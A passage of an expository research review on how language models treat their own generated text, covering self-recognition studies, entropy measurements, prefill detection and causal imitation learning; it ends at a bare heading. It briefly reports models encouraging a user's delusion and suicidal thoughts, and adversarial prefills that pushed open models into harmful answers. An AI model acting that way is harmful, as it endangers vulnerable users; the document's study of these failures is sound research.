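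To test capping against drift, researchers reran individual conversations that had gone wrong, sending exactly the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe that he was discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen, and mentioned that his family was worried. The original Qwen encouraged him. With capping, Qwen stayed measured about AI consciousness and didn't reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognized them as signs of serious distress. The users' original messages still made sense after the new replies, so this kind of replay is practical.

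The user's messages were the same in both versions and the model's replies differed, as the test requires. But capping stayed on until the end, so it could have produced the safer final answers directly, regardless of the earlier replies. To test whether those replies mattered, researchers would need to turn capping off just before the last message. If the model then stayed in character after the capped replies but not after the original ones, its own text would have caused the difference.

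## Whether models can tell their own text from other text

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if something marks them as its own. In a chat, the label on each turn could do this, since the model normally writes everything in the assistant's turns. The text itself could also do it, if a model predicts its own writing better than it predicts other writing. Both signs can mislead, because a developer can put someone else's words under the assistant's label and two models can write in much the same way.

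### What the assistant's label changes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied the effect of the message label alone. They put the same short, neutral descriptions in assistant, user and system messages and compared the internal activity of 25 open models as they read each version. In 13 models, the activity for the assistant version was distinct from the activity for the other two, which were similar to each other. Li and colleagues call this difference a self-index.

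When the researchers asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 models claimed to have written the assistant version more often than the other versions. None of the 12 models without a self-index did so. Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.77 that it had written the assistant version and at most 0.07 for each of the other versions.

In six of the seven models, Li and colleagues then replaced a few components of the internal activity with their values from the user version, and the models stopped claiming to have written the message. The reverse edit made them claim a user's message as their own, though in some models only slightly more often than before. Similar edits also affected a guessing game in which a message announced that its writer had picked the secret number. Nobody asks the model who wrote that message, but it needs this information to decide whether to guess.

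In an ordinary chat, where the label is correct, a model with this mark has the information it needs to treat its own turns differently. But about half of the models lacked the mark, and its presence can depend on small details of formatting. The software for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant turns. When the researchers removed the block and the model answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming the message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The researchers had supplied all the texts, so the mark follows the label and not the author.

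### Asking models which text is theirs

Other researchers have asked models to pick out text that the models really wrote, and early results conflicted. As St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues recount in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text. That year, Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly claimed whichever answer seemed best. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models did about as well as chance when they had to say which of ten models had written a text.

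St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models and traced much of the disagreement to the test format. Models did best when they compared two texts side by side in a user message. In these comparisons, they also tended to claim the better text as their own. How often a model correctly identified its own text closely tracked how often it rated that text higher, so a strong model can score well against a weak one without recognizing its own writing.

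After St. Amand and colleagues adjusted for the difference in strength, most models still beat chance, except in the format with a single text in the assistant's turn. In that format, which is the most like a chatbot looking back at its own conversation, every model's adjusted accuracy was within five percentage points of chance.

Even a model that does well on such tests may be recognizing a style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. The probability was similarly high for summaries by its base version. But it was only 0.05 for summaries the model had written while playing a pirate, compared with 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian.

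The model seems to recognize writing that sounds like its usual assistant persona. Style would be a poor guide to whether the model should treat text as an intervention rather than as evidence, because that depends on who sampled the words. A model that relied on style would treat statements it generated while playing a pirate as evidence, and would ignore a well-informed author who happened to write like an assistant.

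### Lower entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a sign of recognition that doesn't require asking the model anything. They measured the entropy of its next-word probabilities,

H = −Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) log P(w).

Entropy, measured in nats (using natural logarithms), is zero when the model is certain of the next word and 0.69 when two words are equally likely.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. A model that gives one word a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3% has an entropy of 0.02 nats. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely words. But web pages differ from chat replies in subject and format as well as authorship.

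In a narrower comparison with a fixed format, five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model had written more predictable prose than the rest, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern also held when all five models played a pirate or a scientist.

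Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format, but the gap between its own answers and other text was largest in the assistant's turn.

The base version of Llama read the same answers and showed no such gap. This is a weak test of the base model, because the post-trained version had written the answers. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 allowed a better test, since its developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five other models. The table compares each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the other answers.

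| Stage of training | Assistant's turn | User's turn or no chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example replies | Lower | Higher |
| After direct preference optimization, which favors preferred replies over rejected ones | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, by somewhat more | Lower, by more |

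The gap appeared with supervised fine-tuning and spread beyond the assistant's turn with preference optimization. Both methods used text from outside the model, so a model can develop the gap without training on its own samples. These results don't show whether such training would remove the causal error. The base model's result is less certain than the others because the five post-trained models probably wrote tidier answers than a base model does. Tidy answers are easier to predict, which could hide a small advantage for the base model's own text.

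The gap also grew with model size. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Each size class included two or three models.

Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but a model can have low entropy without identifying the author. Text sampled from a model rarely contains tokens to which the model gave low probability. Another author's text contains them more often, and each one may make the model's next predictions less certain. A model that only tracked how well it was predicting the text could show the same gap in entropy.

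### How a surprising word changes the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested part of this explanation by adding a single word to a fixed context. The surprise of a word is S = −log P(w), so a word with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. They chose words from likely to unlikely and recorded how the model's entropy changed from H before the word to H′ after it. A straight line described the results approximately:

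(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

The slope a measures how strongly the model reacts to a word that is more surprising than expected. The intercept β is the change in entropy after a word exactly as surprising as expected.

When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, because that is how entropy is defined. The first term then averages to zero, and only β can make entropy drift up or down. Suppose that a is 0.2 and the entropy is 1 nat (these numbers are made up):

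| Surprise of the added word | Next entropy if β = 0 | Next entropy if β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 nat, as expected | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 nats | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The slope was about the same for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in a chat. The intercept was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat, so in the chat the post-trained model became more confident even after a word that was no more predictable than expected.

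The comparison is limited because the chat measurements all came from the first word of a reply, while the web measurements came from passages of ordinary prose. A first word often determines how the rest of the sentence will go, so entropy might fall after it regardless of who wrote it. Measuring entropy in the middle of replies, both the model's own and other models', would be a fairer test.

The slope has better support. Asvin G. and Lindsey found patterns in Llama's internal activity that track the surprise of the latest word. Pushing the activity toward the high-surprise pattern raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it the other way lowered the entropy.

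Even a base model responds to its own sampling in this way. Its entropy stayed roughly level as it wrote at a temperature of 1, but fell at lower temperatures as the sampler kept picking unsurprising words. In the two-author example, a low temperature likewise made the model more certain of a persona without any new evidence.

### Topics favored before the first word

A model might also become more confident because it already has a topic to write about. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama open-ended requests in eight areas, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. In every area, the post-trained model's replies concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's.

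They then started the reply to the open request with "Haggis is" and compared it with a reply that started the same way after a request to describe haggis. The opening fits the second request, but the model probably wouldn't have chosen it for the first. In all eight areas, the post-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the reply when the opening followed the open request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a question it would otherwise have answered in many ways. The post-trained model's extra uncertainty therefore seems to come from a conflict between the opening and the topic it favored.

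Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as a commitment to a topic before the first word. That is right only if the model would choose the topic in nearly every run. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains why, using a game in which a model supposedly thinks of a number. Before any random draw, the model's internal state is the same in every run with the same prompt, so it can contain a strong preference for 7 but not a 7 in one run and a 4 in another. A choice that differs between runs arises during sampling, and the model's later explanation of it may be made up.

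If Llama picks the same food in 95% of runs, its internal state before the first word is enough to predict the choice almost every time. But if it picks two foods equally often, nothing in that state determines which one it will name, just as nothing in the twenty-questions game fixes the object beforehand.

### Reporting that someone else wrote the words

Models can sometimes say that their reply was prefilled. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

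In some runs, Lindsey also added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread to the part of the conversation before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for it. Adding it only after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. Of the models tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

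This checks whether the word was expected, not whether the model sampled it. Claude accepted a word that it had never sampled because the word matched an apparent intention. By the same logic, it might reject an unlikely word that it did sample. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the related concern that, when experiments plant concepts this way, a model may react to an irregularity and report it without representing its own state.

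Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the same ability in Llama. They told the model that the start of its reply had a 50% chance of being prefilled, then asked after it had answered whether it had been. When an answer to "Think of a food" began with a prefill about haggis, the model usually detected it. The researchers then replaced the model's stored internal record of the question with that of a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, the model's probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five areas where it reliably detected short ones. After the swap, the probability was 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the other four.

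The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyze the answer. Llama therefore seems to compare the question with the answer only when it has to give a verdict. When the researchers split the swap into two parts, the part involving the internal record of surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the other part reproduced the whole effect. The explicit verdict therefore relies on a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy.

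It is less clear that the model uses a stored intention. The record of the question contains what the user asked as well as any plan for the answer. After the swap, the model might recompute what it would have said and accept haggis, since haggis fits a question about haggis.

A separate mechanism would also explain why, in Asvin G.'s tests of authorship, Llama correctly denied having written memorized texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it had very low entropy on them.

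Newer models can also detect some prefills, but their reports don't closely match their behavior. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing against their usual answer. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged an untouched reply. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything.

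Across models and set-ups, the correlation between flagging an insertion and returning to the usual answer was only 0.08. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models flag it more often, but it had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer. In a separate test where models only had to continue an altered conversation, they almost never mentioned the change.

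Models also disown text because of what it says. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to make ten open models give harmful answers. The models labeled about a quarter of these answers as intended. When they labeled an answer as unintended, they mostly cited safety. Weakening the internal direction behind refusals made them label prefilled and natural answers as intended at nearly the same rate.

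### Recognizing one's own text without discounting it

A model could identify every word it had written and still count those words as evidence. To discount them, it would have to leave out the factor P(a | θ), so that its own sentence about a menu doesn't change its belief about the menu.

Training a model to recognize its own text can make it rank that text higher. After St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to do this, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher against other models' answers. When they instead trained it to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. However, Llama 3.1 8B usually ranked its own answers lower after the training.

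The entropy results also seem to be evidence against discounting. A model that treated "cheeseburgers" as an intervention would remain unsure about the menu, so its later predictions should stay spread out. Post-trained models instead become more confident after their own text. Post-training may have strengthened the delusion. Most of the assistant's turns in training are accurate, so a model could learn that what the assistant says is probably true.

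But the extra confidence could also be harmless. If a model already knows what it intends to say, saying it reveals nothing new. The intention is then an observed variable, and conditioning and intervening agree, as they do for a player who can see the prize. Bayes' rule limits how much a predictable word can change any belief:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a) ≤ P(θ) / P(a).

If the model gave its word a probability of 99.7%, reading that word can raise the probability of a hypothesis by at most about 0.3% of its earlier value. If it gave the word a probability of 50%, the hypothesis's probability can double, as it does in the game with the prize and the frog. Most words in Llama's replies are so predictable that they could hardly mislead an ideal Bayesian reader. But one uncertain word is enough to create a false belief, and that word is often the name of a dish or an author.

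A model can also know what it intends to do without knowing the facts that would justify doing it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model imitating a stock trader who had private information. The model may know which stock it is about to buy but lacks the information that made the trader's purchases profitable. If it expects a profit because the trader would have made one, it has the delusion despite knowing its own plan.

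Entropy measures confidence about the next word, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A model can assign a high probability to repeating "cheeseburgers" while its internal state still represents the menu as unknown. The experiments with haggis and bread show that models respond when text differs from what they would have said, which supports the idea of a known intention. The experiments don't test beliefs about anything outside the conversation.

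Tests of confidence in facts are more relevant, and they suggest that the delusion occurs, or at least that the assistant has some bias toward its own statements. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was overconfident when it could see its own earlier choice, and its bias toward keeping that choice disappeared when the prompt attributed the choice to another model.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides a further check. The researchers put each of the four options to a question in the assistant's turn, one at a time, and asked how confident the model was in it. Qwen3 30B rated its confidence on a scale from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1. Its average confidence over all the options was 0.46 higher than when the user gave the same answers. The model could have intended to give at most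 one of the four options, and even if its confidence in that one had gone from 0 to 1, the average would have risen by only 0.25. Much of the increase must therefore have come from answers that the model hadn't intended to give.

These answers were labeled as the assistant's, but the model hadn't sampled them, so the result could also reflect a trained habit of defending whatever appears in the assistant's turn. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask about a fact that the model can't know and keep only the runs in which it was evenly split before answering. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes how to find such runs by tracking which answer a model's probabilities favor before it states one. Researchers could then have the model choose between bets on the fact, since an earlier intention couldn't explain any change in these runs. A model with the delusion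 would accept worse odds on its own answer, while one that was only defending its words would repeat the answer but bet as if it were still evenly split.

The entropy experiments used models much less capable than the best current ones, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and mostly simple questions. The gap grew with size among those models, so it may be larger in current ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey also didn't test agents, whose contexts mix their own words with files and the output of software tools. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding sessions from those of other models but close to chance on chat logs. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the coding sessions it saw as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced.

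## Teaching a model to treat its own actions as interventions

A model that recognizes its own words still needs a rule for what to infer from them. Ortega and colleagues propose that it draw each new action from

P(a<sub>t+1</sub> | do(a<sub>1:t</sub>), o<sub>1:t</sub>),

where a<sub>1:t</sub> stands for its first t actions and o<sub>1:t</sub> for what it observed in response. This is the probability that an informed expert would act this way next, given that someone without the expert's knowledge chose the earlier actions. The model doesn't know the hidden fact θ that would guide the expert, so it averages over the possibilities:

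P(a<sub>t+1</sub> | do(a<sub>1:t</sub>), o<sub>1:t</sub>) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(a<sub>t+1</sub> | θ, a<sub>1:t</sub>, o<sub>1:t</sub>) P(θ | do(a<sub>1:t</sub>), o<sub>1:t</sub>).

The last factor is its belief about θ. If θ stays the same throughout, each new observation changes this belief according to

P(θ | do(a<sub>1:t</sub>), o<sub>1:t</sub>) ∝ P(o<sub>t</sub> | θ, a<sub>1:t</sub>, o<sub>1:t−1</sub>) × P(θ | do(a<sub>1:t−1</sub>), o<sub>1:t−1</sub>).

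As in the slot machine, the factor for the expert's choice of action is absent.

### Thompson sampling

The average can take too long to calculate when θ has many possible values. Thompson sampling, which draws one value of θ and acts as the expert would if that value were correct, gives the same action probabilities without the calculation. In the five-armed slot machine, a program that has pulled one arm without a reward gives that arm a 7.7% chance of being the best. Since the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1, the program pulls the same arm again with probability 0.077 × 0.6 + 0.923 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is also the probability the formula gives.

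In standard Thompson sampling, the player takes the best action for the hypothesis it drew, whereas here it copies the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun had reached the same rule from a different starting point and named it the Bayesian control rule. They imagine a designer who has a list of possible environments and a specialist controller for each, but doesn't know which environment the machine will face. The designer wants a single controller with the smallest possible average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the right specialist. If the controller's past actions count as observations, the best solution is an ordinary Bayesian mixture of the specialists, which has the delusion, but if they count as interventions, the only solution is the Bayesian control rule.

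The Bayesian control rule was tested on slot machines with ten arms, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls each. A simpler strategy, which mostly pulled the arm with the best record and occasionally tried a random one, levelled off at choosing the best arm about 60% of the time. The Bayesian control rule earned less in the early rounds than Gittins indices, a strategy that took several hours to compute in advance, but eventually performed as well.

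The rule doesn't always converge to the right specialist's behavior. Ortega and Braun (2010) proved in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* that it does if the list of environments is finite and two conditions hold. Boundedness requires that, with high probability, the evidence accumulated for the true environment against each rival stays within a fixed distance of its expected value, so that a run of bad luck can't rule out the true environment. Consistency requires that if the right specialist's behavior would never expose a rival as false, the specialist for that rival behaves the same way as the right one.

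Boundedness is strict if taken literally, although Ortega and Braun call these assumptions mild. Random rewards from a slot machine make the accumulated evidence stray from its expected value by roughly the square root of the number of pulls, so the gap eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The rule still works on the five-armed machine because the expected evidence grows faster, in proportion to the number of pulls.

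Consistency fails when a model invents a narrator. The two authors who differ only in how often they use a marker word make the same predictions about the outside world, because it never responds. A model that follows the rule therefore never settles on either author, even though they write differently.

Convergence can also be very slow. In an example from Ortega and Braun, a player gets a reward only after pressing the right one of two buttons k times in a row, without knowing which button is right. An ideal planner presses one button k times, which is enough to identify the right one. The Bayesian control rule draws a new hypothesis before every press, so it switches between the buttons at random and needs about 2<sup>k</sup> presses, or about a million for k = 20.

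Ortega and Braun suggest keeping one hypothesis for several steps, although this can fail in an environment that keeps changing. Doing the same with its narrator would help the model. Drawing an author once and keeping that author for the whole text has the same effect as conditioning on its own words.

Some environments also contain traps, where *Thompson sampling* can try an action it can't undo, as when a software agent deletes the only copy of a file. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) therefore adds a recoverability condition, which requires that switching to the best policy at any time regains most of the value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the average loss per step approaches zero under this condition and another on how the agent discounts future rewards.

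### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A network that only predicts the next symbol can't apply these formulas directly. Ortega and colleagues designed a training method that gives it the right predictions anyway, with the help of an expert who knows θ. One training game goes as follows:

1. The trainer picks θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability for each action that the expert might take next.
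3. The model samples its own action from these probabilities, and the action goes into its memory. Training treats the sampled action as fixed and sends no error signal (gradient) back through it.
4. The expert looks at the situation that the model has reached and reveals what the right action would have been. The model pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that action in step 2. The trainer then discards the expert's answer, so it never enters the model's memory.
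5. The model predicts how the environment will respond to its own action, pays the same kind of penalty on the actual response, and stores the response.

The cycle then repeats from step 2. Step 4 is counterfactual teaching, because the penalty depends on an action that nobody took. Step 5 is factual teaching.

Suppose the player in the game with the prize and the frog must choose twice before anyone opens a box. In recordings, the expert names the same box both times. A model trained on these recordings picks a box at random and then repeats its choice with certainty. Under counterfactual teaching, the expert names box 2 in half of the games where the model picked box 1, so the model learns to give each box a probability of 1/2 on the second choice.

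The method works because the model's choices depend only on what it has seen. Among all the training games that reach a given history, θ is therefore distributed according to the evidence in the observations alone. The average penalty is smallest when

P(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>1:t−1</sub>, o<sub>1:t−1</sub>) = Q(a<sub>t</sub> | do(a<sub>1:t−1</sub>), o<sub>1:t−1</sub>),

where P is the model's prediction and Q describes the expert and the environment. The model uses ordinary conditional probabilities, but training has given them interventional values.

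The table shows what a perfectly trained program would learn on the five-armed machine.

| Probability of pulling a given arm | Before any pull | After it gave no reward | After it gave a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on recordings of the expert | 20% | 27% | 51% |
| Trained by counterfactual teaching | 20% | 14% | 31% |

DAgger uses an expert's corrections as practice for unfamiliar situations, whereas counterfactual teaching uses them to stop the learner from reading its own choices as the expert's. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an older relative of DAgger, if FORWARD uses the same penalty. Still, the expert needs to know nothing that the learner doesn't if the aim is only practice, but must know θ if the aim is to prevent this misreading.

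DAgger also keeps its initial recordings of the expert in the training set, and earlier actions in those recordings are evidence about θ. If the training data doesn't show whether the expert or the learner acted, the learner's predictions will fall between the two rows of the table until its own games outnumber the recordings.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

Suppose a trainer has only recordings for counterfactual teaching. In one recording, the expert opened box 2 and found the prize, but the model picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to a recording that starts with box 1, but in that game the prize was in box 1. Switching this way would put the prize wherever the model looks and teach it the delusion.

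Ortega and colleagues stress that more data wouldn't solve this, even if the recordings contained every possible sequence. Without θ, the trainer can't tell which recordings belong to the same hidden situation. Some assumption about the hidden cause has to come from outside the recordings, and in 2021 they described this as an open problem.

Vuorio and colleagues later proved that recordings can be enough under strong assumptions. θ must stay fixed during each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and each must include every action in every situation infinitely often. The trainer can then use counts from a single recording to separate two factors that an ordinary predictor mixes: how the environment responded to each action and how often the expert chose it. To act, the program weighs each recording by how well its environment matches the responses it has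 seen so far, and ignores how often that expert would have taken the program's own actions.

The slot machine comes close to these conditions because its expert makes mistakes. A recording of 1,000 pulls contains about 100 pulls of each wrong arm, which is enough to estimate what those arms pay. The expert in the box game never opens the wrong box, so no number of recordings would help.

### Experiments on imitation with hidden facts

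Vuorio and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need an expert present during training, though the program must be able to act in the environment. The program first explores, and a network learns to summarize the hidden fact θ from how the environment responds. The program's actions don't depend on the true θ, so the network can't learn to treat them as evidence about θ. The researchers then use this network to infer summaries from the expert's recordings, and train a second network to imitate the expert given those summaries. In use, the program alternates between updating the summary and acting on it.

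On the five-armed machine, with episodes of 100 pulls and ten training runs, this method closely matched the ideal intervening program. An ordinary network trained on the recordings matched the ideal conditioning program just as closely, and did much worse than the expert once it chose its own arms. Trained networks can therefore acquire the delusion in almost exactly the form the theory predicts, at least in a game this simple.

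In the three simulated control tasks (the lunar lander, the running robot and the four-legged robot), the method clearly beat ordinary imitation. It did as well as training with expert corrections in two tasks and came close with the four-legged robot. In that task, the first noisy hint doesn't reveal the direction of the goal, so the robot may set off the wrong way, and expert corrections are especially useful for recovering. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the imitator against a second network that learns to distinguish it from the expert, beat ordinary imitation only on the lunar lander, even with four times as much data per training step.

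Swamy and colleagues withheld a four-legged robot's target speed from the programs controlling it until step 200. From then on, all the programs predicted the expert's actions better, but those that an expert had corrected during training improved most. In their theory, a program that lacks the hidden fact will make early mistakes however it was trained. With corrections, how far it falls short of the expert in the long run depends on the errors it still makes late in the episode and how hard they are to recover from. Without corrections, the guaranteed limit on that shortfall includes all its errors, even the unavoidable early ones, and for some tasks no better guarantee exists.

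Researchers working on self-driving cars have tried to fix imitation learning without an expert or further interaction with the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the standard example of a car that learns to brake whenever its brake light is already on. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a remedy that hides the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network has to rely on its view of the road. Like deleting a chatbot's earlier replies, this loses information, since a car's past motion can show how slippery the road is. Swamy and colleagues doubt that such remedies can have strong guarantees, because in the worst cases a program has to interact with the environment to avoid the error.

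Vuorio and colleagues didn't bound how far an imitator with finite experience would fall short of the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* later gave a bound that covers their setting. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to the imitator's observations. Anything the expert saw but the imitator can't see may be a hidden common cause of those observations and the expert's actions.

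### Learning from histories that the expert didn't produce

The history in counterfactual teaching doesn't have to come from the model itself. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on histories of up to 500 pulls from five-armed machines with random payoffs. The training label for each history was the machine's truly best arm, which the researchers knew because they had created the machine. They had chosen the pulls at random, so only the resulting rewards gave evidence about which arm was best.

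On 200 new machines, the transformer chose arms as well as Thompson sampling when it received a fixed history. When it chose its own pulls from the start, it explored about as well as algorithms designed to explore, although nobody had trained it to do so. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) proves that this kind of training amounts to imitating Thompson sampling, and that the player who produced the histories doesn't need to play well. But the player must not know which arm is best. If the histories came from experts who usually pull the best arm, the model would learn to treat a pull as evidence that the arm is good, and the delusion would return.

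According to *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), the logarithmic penalty leads the model to sample from its beliefs, while a squared-error penalty leads it to average over them. If a hidden fact determines whether a car should pass an obstacle on the left or the right, averaging would steer the car into the obstacle.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained networks follow the rule. An ideal player's beliefs shouldn't depend on the order of past pulls, and its forecast of its own future choices should match its present probabilities on average (the martingale property). The transformer of Lee and colleagues failed the first test on three kinds of slot machine. The second test can't be applied to it because it doesn't predict rewards, but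 two variants that do predict them failed both tests. The networks failed even where they earned nearly as much as Thompson sampling.

These tests can detect a consistent departure from the ideal, but that departure may be small. They also don't test specifically for the delusion, because a network can be sensitive to the order of past pulls without treating them as an expert's advice. A more direct test would hide the reward after a pull and check whether the network becomes more likely to pull the same arm again.

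One of the variants learned by predicting recordings of players who used Thompson sampling. These recordings are safe to imitate in the ordinary way because the players didn't know which arm was best, so their choices contain no hidden knowledge that the model could misinterpret.

### Two versions of every word

In the slot machine, the program always pulls the arms and the machine always gives the rewards, but in a conversation either side can write any word. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat a word x and its intervened version do(x) as two different symbols, and the model has to learn both. There are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible texts of three binary symbols, but 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 possible histories once each symbol can be either observed or intervened on.

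A network can share most of what it learns between the two versions, and one extra mark on each token would be enough to tell them apart. In chat software, the assistant tag can serve as this mark if the model writes all of the assistant's turns and nothing else.

In practice, role tags are only a rough guide to which text the model wrote. They fail with prefills, and when an agent saves a guess to a file and reads it later, because the guess comes back as tool output and looks like an observation. They also fail when a user quotes the assistant's earlier answer, which puts the model's own words under the user tag.

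Even a perfect tag on the model's own words would do nothing without the right training. When developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, knowledgeable people or other models have often written the assistant's turns, and the model learns to predict each word from the ones before it. This factual teaching trains the model to treat tagged words as coming from someone who knows, which is the opposite of what the tag should mean. For the tag to work as do(x), the model would have to write the earlier assistant turns itself, and an informed expert would then have to show it what to say next.

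### Experts who would know the hidden state behind a text

For most text, no such expert exists. The author of a web page is rarely available to say how they would have continued after a sentence the model made up. An annotator who reads the same conversation as the model doesn't know the hidden state either, and may also take the word "cheeseburgers" in the assistant's reply as a sign that the assistant has seen the menu.

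Recordings are unlikely to fill the gap in the way Vuorio and colleagues proved possible, because a document is short and its author usually makes each claim once, without trying the false alternatives. An employee who always names the right dish doesn't try them either, like the expert who never opens the wrong box.

Developers could create suitable cases by hiding a document, such as a menu, from the model and giving it to a teacher. The teacher would name the dish on the menu regardless of what the model had just said, so the model would learn that its own earlier answer doesn't help predict the next one. But it would also learn to imitate a speaker who has read the menu. If cheeseburgers and tacos were equally likely, it would name one at random, and when asked again it would switch to the other dish half the time. Its answers would be useless to a customer even though its beliefs were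 correct.

An assistant that says it hasn't seen the menu would serve a customer better. Developers could teach this with example replies from people who know only what the model knows, and those examples would be as safe to imitate as the recordings of Thompson sampling. Such people are hard to find, though. Writers can avoid looking at a menu, but they can't set aside everything else they know that the model doesn't, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

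## Whether training on a model's own outputs removes the error

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden fact. Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can do without one if it trains on its own actions and their real results. The model's choices can depend on the history h of its earlier actions and observations, but not on θ, which it can't see. Its next action a therefore adds no information about θ:

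P(θ | h, a) = P(θ | h).

In the records of the model's own games, it follows that

P(o | h, a) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(o | θ, h, a) P(θ | h) = P(o | h, do(a)).

When a model trains on its own outputs, ordinary prediction gives the interventional answer. In the game with the prize and the frog, the model finds a frog half the time, so training on these games teaches it to predict a prize with probability 1/2, whichever box it opens.

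Training can remove the error without the model being told where the prize is, but the prize must be in a randomly chosen box before the model picks, and the result must come from the real box. If the model writes the result itself, it writes "prize" every time, and training on those transcripts confirms the mistake. Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that if models' text ends up in a web corpus, relearning from that corpus would only confirm the models' delusions.

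Discarding failures also brings the error back. If a developer keeps only the games in which the model found the prize, the opened box always holds the prize, as in the expert's records. A model that trains only on its correct outputs can learn useful habits, but it also learns to overestimate how often its guesses are right.

### When expert records stay in the training data

Language models also learn from vast amounts of human text. Let w be the share of training games that an expert played, and suppose that the model can't tell these games from its own. It then learns

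P(prize | a) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/2.

With w = 0.8, the model predicts a prize with probability 0.9. Even if experts played only a tenth of the games, it would still predict 0.55.

The remedy therefore depends on how well the model recognizes its own games. Suppose a feature of style appears in 90% of the model's games and 10% of the expert's, again with w = 0.8. Among games with this feature, the expert's share is only 31%, so the predicted probability of a prize falls to 0.65. A feature that never appeared in the expert's games would lower it to 1/2. The expert never finds a frog, so a frog also identifies a game as the model's, but the model sees it only after making the false prediction.

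The order of training matters as well as the shares of human and model-generated text. Developers train on human text first and on the model's outputs later, and the later training can override some of what the model learned before. Douglas and colleagues see an advantage in this order because the model learns the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from plentiful expert data, and a much smaller amount of its own data can then remove the delusion.

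### The padlock game

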